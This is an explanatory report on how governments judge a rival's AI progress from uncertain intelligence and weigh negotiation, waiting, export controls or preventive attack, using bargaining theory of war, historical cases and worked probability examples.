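# How states judge a rival's AI progress and decide whether to negotiate, wait or act

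## The choice a government faces when a rival advances in AI

Governments competing in artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge their rivals' progress, usually from incomplete information, and decide how to respond. Suppose an intelligence service reports that a laboratory in a rival country has trained a model far better than any the laboratory has released. The report rests on one human source and a sharp rise in a data centre's electricity use. Nobody outside the laboratory has used the model. The government can offer talks, wait for better information, try to slow the rival down, or try to damage the programme by sabotage or open attack. Each option makes sense only if certain claims in the report are true.

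*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise on a similar case by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation. The players, advising the US president, received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a 200-billion-dollar programme to reach artificial general intelligence within twelve months. Among other things, they had to judge whether that timetable was technically credible.

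### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A single AGI system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a supply convoy as well as the people who do those jobs now. Definitions differ in how much they require. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, also requires that the system can improve itself autonomously, because forecasts of explosive growth and transformed armies depend on that ability. His definition appears in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Predd and colleagues report that players' definitions of AGI affected their advice in the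 RAND exercise, because the definitions influenced how much time they thought the government had.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Models can lose this status quickly. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the top two places in the ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, was third. By mid-September, newer models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

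Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. The United States restricts compute when it stops a Chinese company from buying advanced chips. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can run and test it. V4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an example. The model in the opening case is not open-weight, and only its makers can test it.

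A capability estimate is a government's judgement of what a rival's AI can do now and how fast it is improving, including how uncertain that judgement is. Part of one became public in March 2026, when the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released its annual threat assessment. The assessment called China the "most capable competitor in this field", according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. This is a ranking, and a full estimate would also include how fast China's AI is improving and how confident the US is in its judgement.

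The lead, or gap, is the distance between two countries' best systems, usually stated in months. If the follower's best model in October does what the leader's best model did in March, the lead is seven months, which is near the top of the range of public estimates that The Cipher Brief gives for China's open models. A window of advantage is a period when a state is stronger relative to a rival than it expects to be later. Anthropic applies this idea to the United States. It argues that Washington and its allies may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they enforce chip controls and stop Chinese developers from copying American models, but that the opportunity to do so may soon pass. Anthropic competes with the developers it wants to hold back, which is a reason to look for other evidence about how long the window will last.

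### The options and what each one stakes

Negotiation can mean anything from an emergency telephone line to binding limits on training. Mueller lists some milder forms, such as technology exchange between American and Chinese firms, or openness about a programme to calm suspicion. He adds that inducements work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A government that opens talks because of the report is betting that the rival still has something to gain from a bargain and that each side can check whether the other is keeping the agreement (verification). It is also betting that the rival will not break the terms once it has grown stronger, a risk known as the commitment problem. If the report is false, the government may make concessions in return for restraint in a programme that does not exist.

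A government that waits puts off its own decision, usually to learn more. It might give its intelligence service three months to find a second source, betting that nothing irreversible will happen while the rival's laboratory keeps working. It can also use the time to protect itself. Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare counters to whatever AI-enabled weapons an adversary might field. They do not present it as a way to win the race or to limit its pace. Much of it would be worth doing whether or not the report about the rival turned out to be true, but the government would be paying for protection against dangers that may never come.

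Slowing the rival means using measures short of force to delay its progress. The main example so far is export controls. According to RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, US-led restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines limit the compute available to Chinese developers, who must then choose between improving models now and building up their own supply for later. A government that chooses this policy relies heavily on its estimate of the rival, because the policy works only if the rival depends on what is denied and the delay takes hold before the advance matters. If the laboratory in the opening case has already finished training, a ban on new chips comes too late to prevent the model, although it may limit how many copies the laboratory can run.

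A government can also attack. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them as possible targets. The methods range from missiles and cyberattacks to assassination and sabotage too subtle to notice. An attack can be preventive or pre-emptive, depending on the reason for it. Preventive action is force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no attack by the rival is imminent, such as bombing a data centre because its next model might decide a war in five years' time. Pre-emptive action is force used because the attacker believes that the rival is about to strike. Bombing the same data centre would be pre-emptive if the government thought that the rival would launch a crippling cyberattack from it tomorrow. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not.

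An attack leaves less room for a mistaken estimate than any other course. The attacker has to be right that the advance is real, that the target is where it thinks, that destroying the target will delay the rival for long enough, and that the advance is more dangerous than the retaliation would be. Even a small covert operation, which seems less risky, can start an escalation if it is exposed, and Mueller notes that an attack subtle enough to deny may also achieve less.

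A government can also speed up its own programme while taking any of these courses. Predd and colleagues record that players in the RAND exercise often asked for more capital investment and looser energy regulation. A government can also copy its rival's technology, and CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first.

### Four questions inside one estimate

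To act on the intelligence report in the opening case, the government needs answers to four separate questions: what the rival has now, how fast it is progressing, what it intends, and what power the capability would bring. An analyst can answer one of them well and another badly.

A rival's present capability is hard to judge because outsiders can test only what a developer lets them use. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models it has not made public, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than published comparisons suggest. Suppose the source in the opening case exaggerated, and the extra electricity went into serving customers of an old model. A government that believed the report might sabotage the data centre of a programme no more advanced than it was the year before. Analysts call this a false alarm. The opposite error, a missed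 warning, is the failure to see that a rival is close.

A rival's speed is harder to judge than its position, because it takes several measurements, each of which may be distorted. Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth in about two months because other developers released better models. Some of a rival's progress may also come from distillation, which is the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a developer that catches up by copying may slow down once it has nothing left to copy. However, the committee was also arguing for penalties on such extraction, and showing that distillation happens does not establish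 how much of the progress it explains.

Suppose the report is accurate about the laboratory's current model, but government analysts expect the next improvement to take two years when it will take four months. The government decides to wait for a second source to confirm the report. By the time the confirmation arrives, the rival has improved its model again and has less reason to accept a deal that it might have welcomed earlier.

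Evidence about China's intentions is mixed. According to the US threat assessment, Beijing aims to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. RAND found in 2025 that Chinese discussion of AI focused on economic and industrial uses, while some people in Washington spoke of a race to AGI. More than a year later, Stokes judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. In CNAS's report, he described China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix". These findings are compatible, since a state can want to lead the world in AI without staking everything on AGI. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders may also be content to let Americans get there first, then copy the result and put it to better use.

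Misjudging the rival's purpose leads to a different kind of mistake. If the laboratory built its model to run factories, but the foreign government takes it for a bid for military dominance, that government might impose sweeping export controls to slow a military programme that the rival does not have. The controls would reduce sales for its own chip makers and give the rival's leaders a reason to start one.

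The last question is how much power a lead in AI would give a state. CNAS stresses that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, at a cost that compares well with other means, and that this could sometimes fail. The Cipher Brief observes that armed forces take years to absorb new AI, so a lead of a few months is nearly meaningless on the battlefield. RAND (July 2026) treats the development of AGI as one of five national races, which also include military use and economic adoption.

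James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, takes this argument furthest. He argues that AGI is unlikely to make any state highly confident that a first strike would disarm a nuclear opponent whose forces are well arranged. Submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find, and nobody can rehearse the attack under real conditions. Even a near-perfect missile defence would push the opponent towards other ways of delivering a bomb, such as smuggling. A state with AGI could therefore extract only limited concessions from a nuclear power. Fearon is less sure about conventional war, where he allows that a one-sided cyber advantage could matter greatly, at least for a short time.

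If Fearon is right, a government that wrongly believes the new model has made its nuclear deterrent worthless will bargain badly. It might give way in a territorial dispute to obtain limits on the model, even though the rival could never have carried out the threat. Mueller holds that leaders' beliefs about the pace of AI progress matter more for stability than the actual pace, and this applies to both Washington and Beijing. Chinese leaders have to ask the same four questions about American laboratories, and Mueller mentions that they may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

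### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China because they have the strongest models and each treats the other as its main competitor. RAND expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States. The Gulf states have money and want to become a third centre, but they are building with American partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia. Much of the published analysis comes from American institutes, agencies and committees, and it covers how Washington assesses Beijing more than the reverse.

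There is no public record of a state attacking a rival to stop it from reaching AGI, but states have attacked data centres. In March 2026 Fortune (2026) reported Iranian strikes on Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. Iran said it attacked them because Amazon's cloud services support American military intelligence. By August, Iran and the United States had between them hit at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The strikes show that data centres are easy to reach with cheap drones and difficult to harden. They are weak evidence of whether a state would start a conflict over an AI lead, because this war was already under way and Iran was targeting the computers for what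 they were doing for its enemy at the time.

Claims about an attack to prevent AGI therefore rest on theory, analogy and exercises. Theory can show which choices follow from stated assumptions. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a simple game between the United States and China in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though both would grow richer by cooperating. In another RAND model, both sides accelerate until they find a way to coordinate. The results differ because the games differ, and neither result comes from observing what governments do.

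The nuclear record contains real decisions by leaders who feared a rival's programme and had poor information about it. The analogy with AI is imperfect, because a data centre has far more civilian uses than a uranium plant. Exercises record how experienced people reason through an invented crisis, but the players know that nobody will die.

Other sources are more relevant to estimating a rival's progress than to choosing a response. Tests measure what released models can do today, but they don't cover unreleased work inside laboratories. Intelligence gathering can cover that work, though with less certainty. The conduct of the two governments shows what they were willing to do but only partly reveals why.

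Expert analysis combines all of this evidence, and the better analysts admit its limits. CNAS, for example, describes its own method as "informed speculation". In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to preventive war. They judged such a war unlikely in absolute terms, and thought a state more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

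## Why a coming shift in power can make a state act early

A state may attack a growing rival even if it does not expect that rival to attack. The bargaining theory of war explains why. In this theory, war is one way to divide something that two states both want, such as territory, trade or influence over their neighbours, and the central question is why they would fight instead of negotiating a division.

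### Why war usually leaves room for a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the cost of fighting. In his example, two players can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each player, which is an expected $50 in winnings minus the $20 fee. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. Fighting would use up $40 in total, so peace leaves a $40 surplus that the players divide by bargaining.

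The same result holds when one side is stronger. Suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability p, and war would cost A an amount a and its opponent B an amount b. A accepts any share above p − a, and B will concede any share below p + b. The range of shares both accept is therefore a + b wide, whatever p is. If A is stronger, it can demand more, but its strength alone gives it no reason to fight. Fearon assumes that neither state likes gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it.

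Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to agree. One is that governments have private information about their own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russia refused to make real concessions to Japan because its leaders thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan's leaders had better intelligence and knew how much their army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and revealing their plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

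The other reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each government knows exactly how strong the other is. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argued that theorists had focused too much on hidden information. Their models implied that a government with full knowledge of its rival's demands would always rather meet them than fight. Powell's main counterexample is Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims. As Britain became surer of them, it stopped making concessions and war became more likely.

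### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a region that yields benefits of 1 a year. Both use a discount factor of 0.9, so a benefit of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next year and 0.81 if it arrives the year after. Holding the region permanently is therefore worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 today. One state is declining. It would win a war with probability 0.7 this year, but only 0.4 from next year onwards. The winner would keep the region permanently, and fighting would reduce the declining state's payoff by 1.

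If it fights now, it can expect:

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is the whole year's benefit, which is 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to the declining state, so the rival can offer it a settlement worth 3 and no more. Seen from today, peace is worth:

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7

The declining state attacks, even though both states could do better. Suppose war would also cost the rival 1. With a 0.3 chance of winning, the rival can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from a war this year. If it promised the declining state 65 per cent of the benefits every year, the promise would be worth 6.5 to the declining state and leave 3.5 for the rival. Both would prefer that to war. But next year the declining state would accept a settlement worth 3, so the rival would have no reason to keep giving it more than twice as much. The declining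 state knows in advance that no court can enforce the promise.

A smaller shift would leave room for a deal. If q is the declining state's chance of winning next year, peace is worth at least as much as war when 1 + 0.9 × (10q − 1) is at least 6, so q must be at least about 0.66. The declining state's chance of winning is 0.7 now, so it can tolerate a fall of only about four percentage points in one year. In Fearon's general version, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, δ is the discount factor and c is the declining state's cost of war. In this example, the left side is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining state attacks.

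Fearon stresses that the declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an attack. He applies this to 1914, when German and Austrian leaders expected a stronger Russia to pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but the promise would have meant little because Austria would have had to accept a bolder policy once Russia was stronger. The declining state cannot bind itself either. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting worse terms, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would not need to fight now.

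### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that the rising state will take the whole surplus once it is stronger. Powell's version allows the rising state to give up everything beyond what it could get by fighting. A war next year would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the rising state, so it could credibly leave the other 5 to the declining state. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is still less than 6, but a deal would become possible once the declining state's chance of winning next year was above about 0.46, instead of 0.66. The size of the shift that the two states can go through without war therefore depends heavily on how hard the rising state is expected to bargain.

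Powell's general condition for war compares the shift in power with the surplus, which is the value the states keep by not fighting. In the example, war would be worth 2 to the rival this year and 5 next year, or 4.5 after discounting, so the shift is worth 2.5. Fighting now would give the state 6 and the rival 2, which is 2 less in total than the region is worth, so the surplus is 2. Because the shift is bigger than the surplus, no promise the rival could keep will prevent the war. Pre-emptive attacks can follow the same logic when striking first is a large advantage, because a state that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

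The theory also assumes that a war settles the dispute for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that it does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem unless one of the states is completely destroyed. If the loser recovers, the winner faces the same rival again a few years later. The value of 0.7 × 10 is therefore too high for a raid that only delays a programme, because the attacker gains some time rather than the whole prize.

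The example also assumes that each state is a single decision-maker with a known chance of winning. The problem is harder when the size of the shift is uncertain. Powell drops the single decision-maker assumption and considers a government that is more likely to stay in office if it fights and wins than if it settles. Such a government may choose war even when a deal would be better for the country, because its domestic opponents cannot commit to sharing the benefits with it after it loses power.

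Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads. On this view, Fearon's model can identify dangerous situations but cannot predict which of them will lead to war.

Powell adds a reason to attack that does not depend on a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, although he apparently believed that deterrence would work. In Powell's model, if both states are very patient, at least one prefers war when it would permanently destroy a smaller share of their joint resources than they spend on arms each year.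 For example, if they spend 15 per cent on arms every year and a war would destroy 10 per cent, at least one would rather fight.

### Do states really act on closing windows?

Historians described preventive war long before anyone modelled it. A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. The political scientist Jack Levy is more cautious in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), where he treats prevention as a motive that contributes to wars, usually alongside other causes. He expects the motive to be stronger when leaders think their state is declining quickly, will end up far behind, will probably have to fight the rival later anyway, and could win now with acceptable losses. The decline is relative, so leaders of a growing state can still have this motive if a rival is growing faster.

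Levy draws much of his evidence from historians of Germany before the First World War. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said in 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". Frederick the Great also believed that war was inevitable when he started the Seven Years' War. In Fearon's model, a state can have a reason to attack without this belief if it expects bad terms later. But Levy's cases suggest that leaders are more willing to risk attacking when they think they will have to fight anyway.

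This evidence is hard to judge because leaders who want a war for other reasons can say they are preventing a worse one, as Levy acknowledges. The historian Fritz Fischer saw Germany's decision in 1914 as unprovoked aggression, partly because he would call a war preventive only if the other side was really planning to attack within a few years. Levy replies that the motive depends on what the attacker believed, whatever the target intended. That definition is reasonable, but it requires historians to infer leaders' beliefs from documents those leaders had reasons to slant.

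In *Causes of War* (1999), Van Evera studies the same pressure in terms of windows of opportunity (fading chances to attack successfully) and windows of vulnerability (growing exposure to attack). He argues that windows can lead to war in three ways, only the first of which is a deliberate preventive war. A declining state may attack because it prefers a war now to a war later. It may rush its diplomacy to settle disputes while it is still strong, and make mistakes in its haste. It may also give up on diplomacy because it expects the rising state to break any agreement, and leave the dispute to get worse.

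Van Evera estimates that nine major wars since 1756 have arguably resulted from windows or from false beliefs about them. He tests the theory on Japan in 1940–41, Germany in 1933–45 and the United States in 1950–54. He finds that real windows are rare and usually small, which limits how much the theory can explain, but that governments often exaggerate them. If he is right, a government's estimate of its rival can cause a war that the actual balance of power would not. His count of wars leaves out the governments that believed a window was closing and did nothing.

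In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow examined whether states attack when they have a temporary military advantage. He wrote while Americans were debating whether Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability" for the United States, and he doubted that such an advantage is enough to make leaders attack. Levy replies that Lebow mostly compared states that had a favourable balance of forces, rather than states that feared decline. A state that is strong and expects to stay strong loses little by waiting, so its restraint is little evidence of what it would do if it expected to become weak. Lebow's evidence still counts against the simpler idea that states attack whenever they have the advantage.

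Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), argues that the most dangerous state is usually a dominant military power that expects a deep and lasting decline. Such a state is still strong enough to win and has the most to lose by waiting. His cases include Germany in 1914, which had the strongest army in Europe while its leaders feared Russia's growth. In Fearon's account of the same crisis, fear of decline only partly explains the war. It made German leaders willing to accept a serious risk of war, but they seem at first to have hoped that Russia would back down, and other causes turned the crisis into a war.

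Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, found that power shifts had only sometimes led to war. No democracy had ever started a preventive war against a rising challenger, although declining authoritarian leaders had preferred that course. This is an important objection to any theory based on power alone, but it covers only wars, not every use of force. Levy classes Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as preventive and suggests that leaders may need less conviction that war is inevitable to order a limited attack, because it carries fewer risks. A democracy that would never start a preventive war might therefore still consider a single raid.

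In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley apply the argument to the challenger. They say a rising power is most dangerous when its growth stalls and its rivals begin to encircle it, because its leaders then see their best chance slipping away. They cite Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941. They think China is reaching this stage because its population is ageing, its economy is slowing and its neighbours are increasingly hostile, and they expect the danger to be greatest in the 2020s.

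The argument depends on whether China has peaked and, even more, on whether its leaders think it has. A government that expects to overtake its rival has a good reason to wait. Beijing's reported aim of becoming the leading AI power by 2030 fits that expectation better than a belief in decline, although worried governments also set ambitious targets. A country can peak in some kinds of power while gaining in others, and the theory does not predict which kinds its leaders will care about most.

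Two rivals can fear decline at the same time. Levy suggests that this may have happened before the Franco-Prussian War, when France feared Prussia's growth and Prussia worried about French army reforms. It can happen when one government misreads the trend, or when the two measure power differently, for example if one compares global influence and the other compares forces in its own region. Each government may then think that it is the one that cannot safely wait.

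### What reduces the pressure to act early

A slower shift leaves more time for bargaining. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning in the worked example falls from 0.7 to 0.4 in equal steps over seven years instead of in a single year. A deal is possible in every year, even if the rival takes the whole surplus each time. The final balance of power is the same, but the rival can compensate the declining state for each small loss out of that year's benefits.

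The effect of a costlier war depends on who bears the cost and how the states divide the surplus. If only the declining state's cost rises, the rival can demand more next year because the declining state is more afraid to fight. The declining state would then prefer peace only if its cost rose from 1 to about 6, more than half the value of the region. If the cost rises for both states and the rival leaves the surplus to the declining state, an increase from 1 to about 1.3 each is enough. A threat that makes war worse for both states is therefore far more effective at preventing war when the rival is also willing to bargain generously.

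The rising state could also limit the shift itself, by giving up part of what is making it stronger or by helping the declining state keep pace. Fearon sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. In the worked example, the rival has to give up about 26 of its 30 percentage points of extra strength to prevent a war if it will later take the whole surplus, but only about 6 if it will leave the surplus to the declining state. The rival could also hand over a large amount in advance. If it could provide another 2.3 this year from other resources, peace would be worth as much as war to the declining state.

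A rising state can restrain itself only if it controls its own growth. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* discusses Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's argument that shifts large enough to cause a war tend to come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear programme. A government can decide not to make such an investment, but it cannot easily promise to stop its economy from growing.

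Some concessions make the problem worse because they strengthen the state that receives them. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more. Fearon showed that two states can trade territory peacefully if each transfer changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. A transfer that changes the odds suddenly, such as control of a mountain pass, can lead to war. Powell calculates that when both states are patient and the one giving ground sets the terms, a war that would destroy a fifth of what is at stake is certain only if the odds shift by more than 25 percentage points. If the state demanding the concession sets the terms, a sudden shift of any size can lead to war.

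Finally, the rising state may have a reason to be patient and take less than it could. Suppose that a war next year would also cost it trade worth 0.6. War would then be worth 4.4 to it instead of 5, so it could credibly promise to leave the declining state 5.6. Peace would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.6 = 6.04 to the declining state, just more than war. The rising state might still be tempted to offer only 3, since the declining state would accept it. It has less reason to do so if the trade continues only while it keeps its word, which is why Mueller recommends inducements that depend on continued good behaviour. Patience in the declining state makes peace harder, because the more that state cares about the distant future, the less one year of generous concessions can make up for many years of weakness.

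## Whether to act, wait or negotiate when intelligence is uncertain

A government watching a rival's AI programme can only estimate, from incomplete reports, the probability that the rival is close to a dangerous advance, whereas the declining state in the bargaining example knew exactly how far its chance of winning would fall. The government must decide how high that probability has to be before it acts, and whether waiting for another report is too risky.

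### How likely the danger has to be

Suppose that acting costs C, whether or not the danger turns out to be real. If the rival is close and nobody stops it, the government loses L. Acting prevents that loss with probability s. Let p be the probability that the rival is close. A government that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. A government that acts pays C for certain and still suffers the loss if the rival is close and the action fails, so its expected loss is C + (1 − s)pL. Acting is the better choice only when:

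p > C ÷ (sL)

With invented values of C = 20, s = 0.5 and L = 100, the threshold is 20 ÷ 50, or 40 per cent. If the action has a one-in-four chance of working, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If the chance is below one in five, the government should not act even when certain of the danger. A chip restriction with C = 2 and a 10 per cent chance of averting the loss has a lower threshold, 20 per cent. A government that puts the probability of the danger at 30 per cent could therefore have good reason to restrict chips but not to bomb a data centre.

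L is probably the hardest of these values to estimate for AI. If Fearon is right that a state with AGI could extract only limited concessions from a nuclear power, L might be 50 instead of 100, and the threshold would be 80 per cent. Leaders who expect a catastrophe will act at a much lower probability. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, connect the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government treats an unlikely but very damaging event as if it were certain. With the same C and s, a 1 per cent chance justifies acting only if the loss would be at least 4,000.

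Mistakes about the cost matter just as much. David Lake, a political scientist who debated the Iraq war with Debs and Monteiro, objected that the Bush administration had ignored the cost of governing the country afterwards. If the true cost in the example is 45, the threshold is 90 per cent, and a government that assumed 20 will attack at probabilities too low to justify it.

### How reports change the estimate

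Suppose the government starts with a 10 per cent estimate that the rival is close. Its intelligence service gives a warning 80 per cent of the time when a rival is close and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the rival would be close in 100 and not close in 900. The service would give 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so a single warning raises the estimate to 80 ÷ 260, or about 31 per cent. This is still below the threshold, even though the service is right in 80 per cent of all cases.

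A second, independent warning would follow in 64 of the 80 true cases and 36 of the 180 false ones. Of the 100 cases with both warnings, 64 are true, so the estimate is now 64 per cent, and acting is better than doing nothing.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. An analyst who began at 1 per cent would be only 14 per cent sure after the same two warnings, and would advise against acting. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that in international politics "the most important judgments also tend to be the most subjective". Nobody has a record of past AGI programmes from which to calculate the 10 per cent starting estimate or the service's rate of false alarms. The arithmetic can still help two advisers find out whether they disagree about the reports, the starting estimate or the consequences of acting.

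### The value of waiting for another report

With the estimate at 64 per cent, acting now has an expected loss of 20 + 0.5 × 64 = 52. The government could instead wait for a third report. There is a 58 per cent chance that this report will be another warning, which would raise the estimate to 88 per cent. The government would then act, with an expected loss of about 64. There is a 42 per cent chance that the report will contain no warning, which would lower the estimate to 31 per cent. The government would then hold back, with an expected loss of about 31. The weighted average of these two losses is about 50, so waiting is slightly better than acting now.

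Waiting helps only because the third report might change the decision. If the estimate were already 90 per cent, a report without a warning would lower it to 69 per cent, so the government would act anyway and gain nothing by waiting.

The calculation also assumes that the government will still be able to act when the report arrives. If the rival finishes its model or moves it somewhere safe first, the government can only accept an expected loss of 64. Waiting has a higher expected loss than acting once the probability of this happening exceeds about 14 per cent. If this can happen only when the rival really is close, a probability of 12.5 per cent in those cases is enough. The government therefore needs to estimate how fast the rival is progressing before it can decide whether to spend three months improving its estimate of how close the rival is.

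Two warnings justify an estimate of 64 per cent only if the sources are independent. If the second source is repeating the first, the estimate should stay at 31 per cent. If there is an even chance that the second report is a copy, a second warning is 90 per cent likely when the rival is close and 60 per cent likely when it is not. The warning then raises the estimate to exactly 40 per cent, and the government has no clear reason to act. The error grows with each copy counted as a new warning. An analyst who treats five copies of one warning as independent will be 99 per cent sure of something that is only 31 per cent likely.

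In the case that opened the report, the evidence was one human source and a sharp rise in a data centre's electricity use. These count as two warnings if analysts measured the electricity without knowing about the source, but if the source noticed the rise and guessed the reason, the government has only one piece of evidence. Two agencies can also make the same mistake without sharing a source, for example if both assume that a large increase in power use always means a training run.

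### When the rival can arm in secret

The rival chooses whether to have a programme, and it can base that choice on how likely it is to be caught. The calculation so far leaves this out by treating the programme as a fact to discover. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this choice. A target state can invest in military capabilities that arrive only in the next period. Its opponent may or may not detect the investment, and can start a preventive war before the capabilities arrive.

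If the opponent always detects the target's investment in arms, there is no war, because the opponent can deter the target by threatening to attack as soon as it starts arming. The target also has no reason to arm if the capability is worth less than it costs. If a preventive war would hurt the opponent more than the shift in power would, the opponent tolerates the arming. War becomes possible when the shift is worth fighting to prevent and the target has a good chance of hiding its work.

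Suppose that arming costs the target 0.1 and that the new capability would shift 0.4 from the opponent to the target. A preventive war would destroy 0.2, and the opponent has an even chance of detecting the programme. There are no false alarms, so the opponent always attacks when it detects a programme. Its decision is harder when it detects nothing. If it never attacked without evidence, the target would certainly arm, because arming would gain it 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 on average and cost only 0.1. But if the target were certain to arm, the opponent should attack even without evidence. Arming would then be pointless, so the target would stop, and the opponent would no longer have any reason to attack.

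In equilibrium, neither state can predict exactly what the other will do. With these values, the target arms with probability two-thirds, and the opponent attacks half the time when it sees no sign of arming. War breaks out in two-thirds of cases, and a quarter of those wars are mistaken because the target was not arming. When the opponent sees no sign of arming, it puts the chance of a hidden programme at 50 per cent, which equals the decision rule's threshold for an attack that is sure to succeed (0.2 ÷ 0.4).

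In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection makes war less likely. If the opponent detects 70 per cent of programmes instead of 50 per cent, the chance of war falls from 67 to 62 per cent, and the share of mistaken wars falls from 25 to 6 per cent. At 75 per cent, the target no longer gains from attempting a programme, and there is peace. Debs and Monteiro prove that the direction of these effects holds generally in the model. A small improvement in intelligence may therefore achieve little unless it is enough to make hiding a programme no longer worthwhile.

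When war is less destructive, a larger share of wars are mistaken. If the war in the example destroys only 0.1, the target is more cautious and arms only 40 per cent of the time. But the opponent still attacks half the time when it sees nothing, and half of all wars are now mistaken. A war that stops the target from arming for longer has the same effect, because the attacker gets more years of safety from a single war. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. A government that develops a precise cyberweapon for disabling a rival's training runs should therefore expect to be tempted to use it on weaker evidence.

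The model's exact percentages depend on states being indifferent between two courses and choosing at random, which is not how leaders decide on war. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why a lack of evidence may fail to reassure. Lake objected that in 2003 everyone in the American administration was sure that Iraq was developing banned weapons, so uncertainty could not explain the war. Debs and Monteiro replied that officials could not rule the weapons out and doubted that they would detect a future programme in time. The two accounts imply different remedies, since better intelligence helps leaders who are unsure but may not sway those who have made up their minds.

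### When the programme takes years

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) also models how a nuclear weapons programme progresses. A state has to solve a series of technical problems before it has a weapon, and how long each one takes depends partly on chance. Its opponent occasionally receives information about whether the state is investing and which stage it has reached.

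An invented example shows how suspicion can grow, and lead to an attack, without any new evidence. Suppose a programme has an early and a late stage. Each year, it has a 20 per cent chance of solving the early problems and, once those are solved, a 25 per cent chance of solving the late ones, which may happen in the same year. The opponent would know at once if the programme succeeded, for example because of a test explosion. If the opponent hears nothing, it should put the chance that the programme has reached the late stage at 16 per cent after one year, 27 per cent after two and 41 per cent after four. If it attacks when its estimate reaches 40 per cent, it will attack in the fourth year. A reliable report in the third year that the programme was still in its early stage would have reset the estimate to zero.

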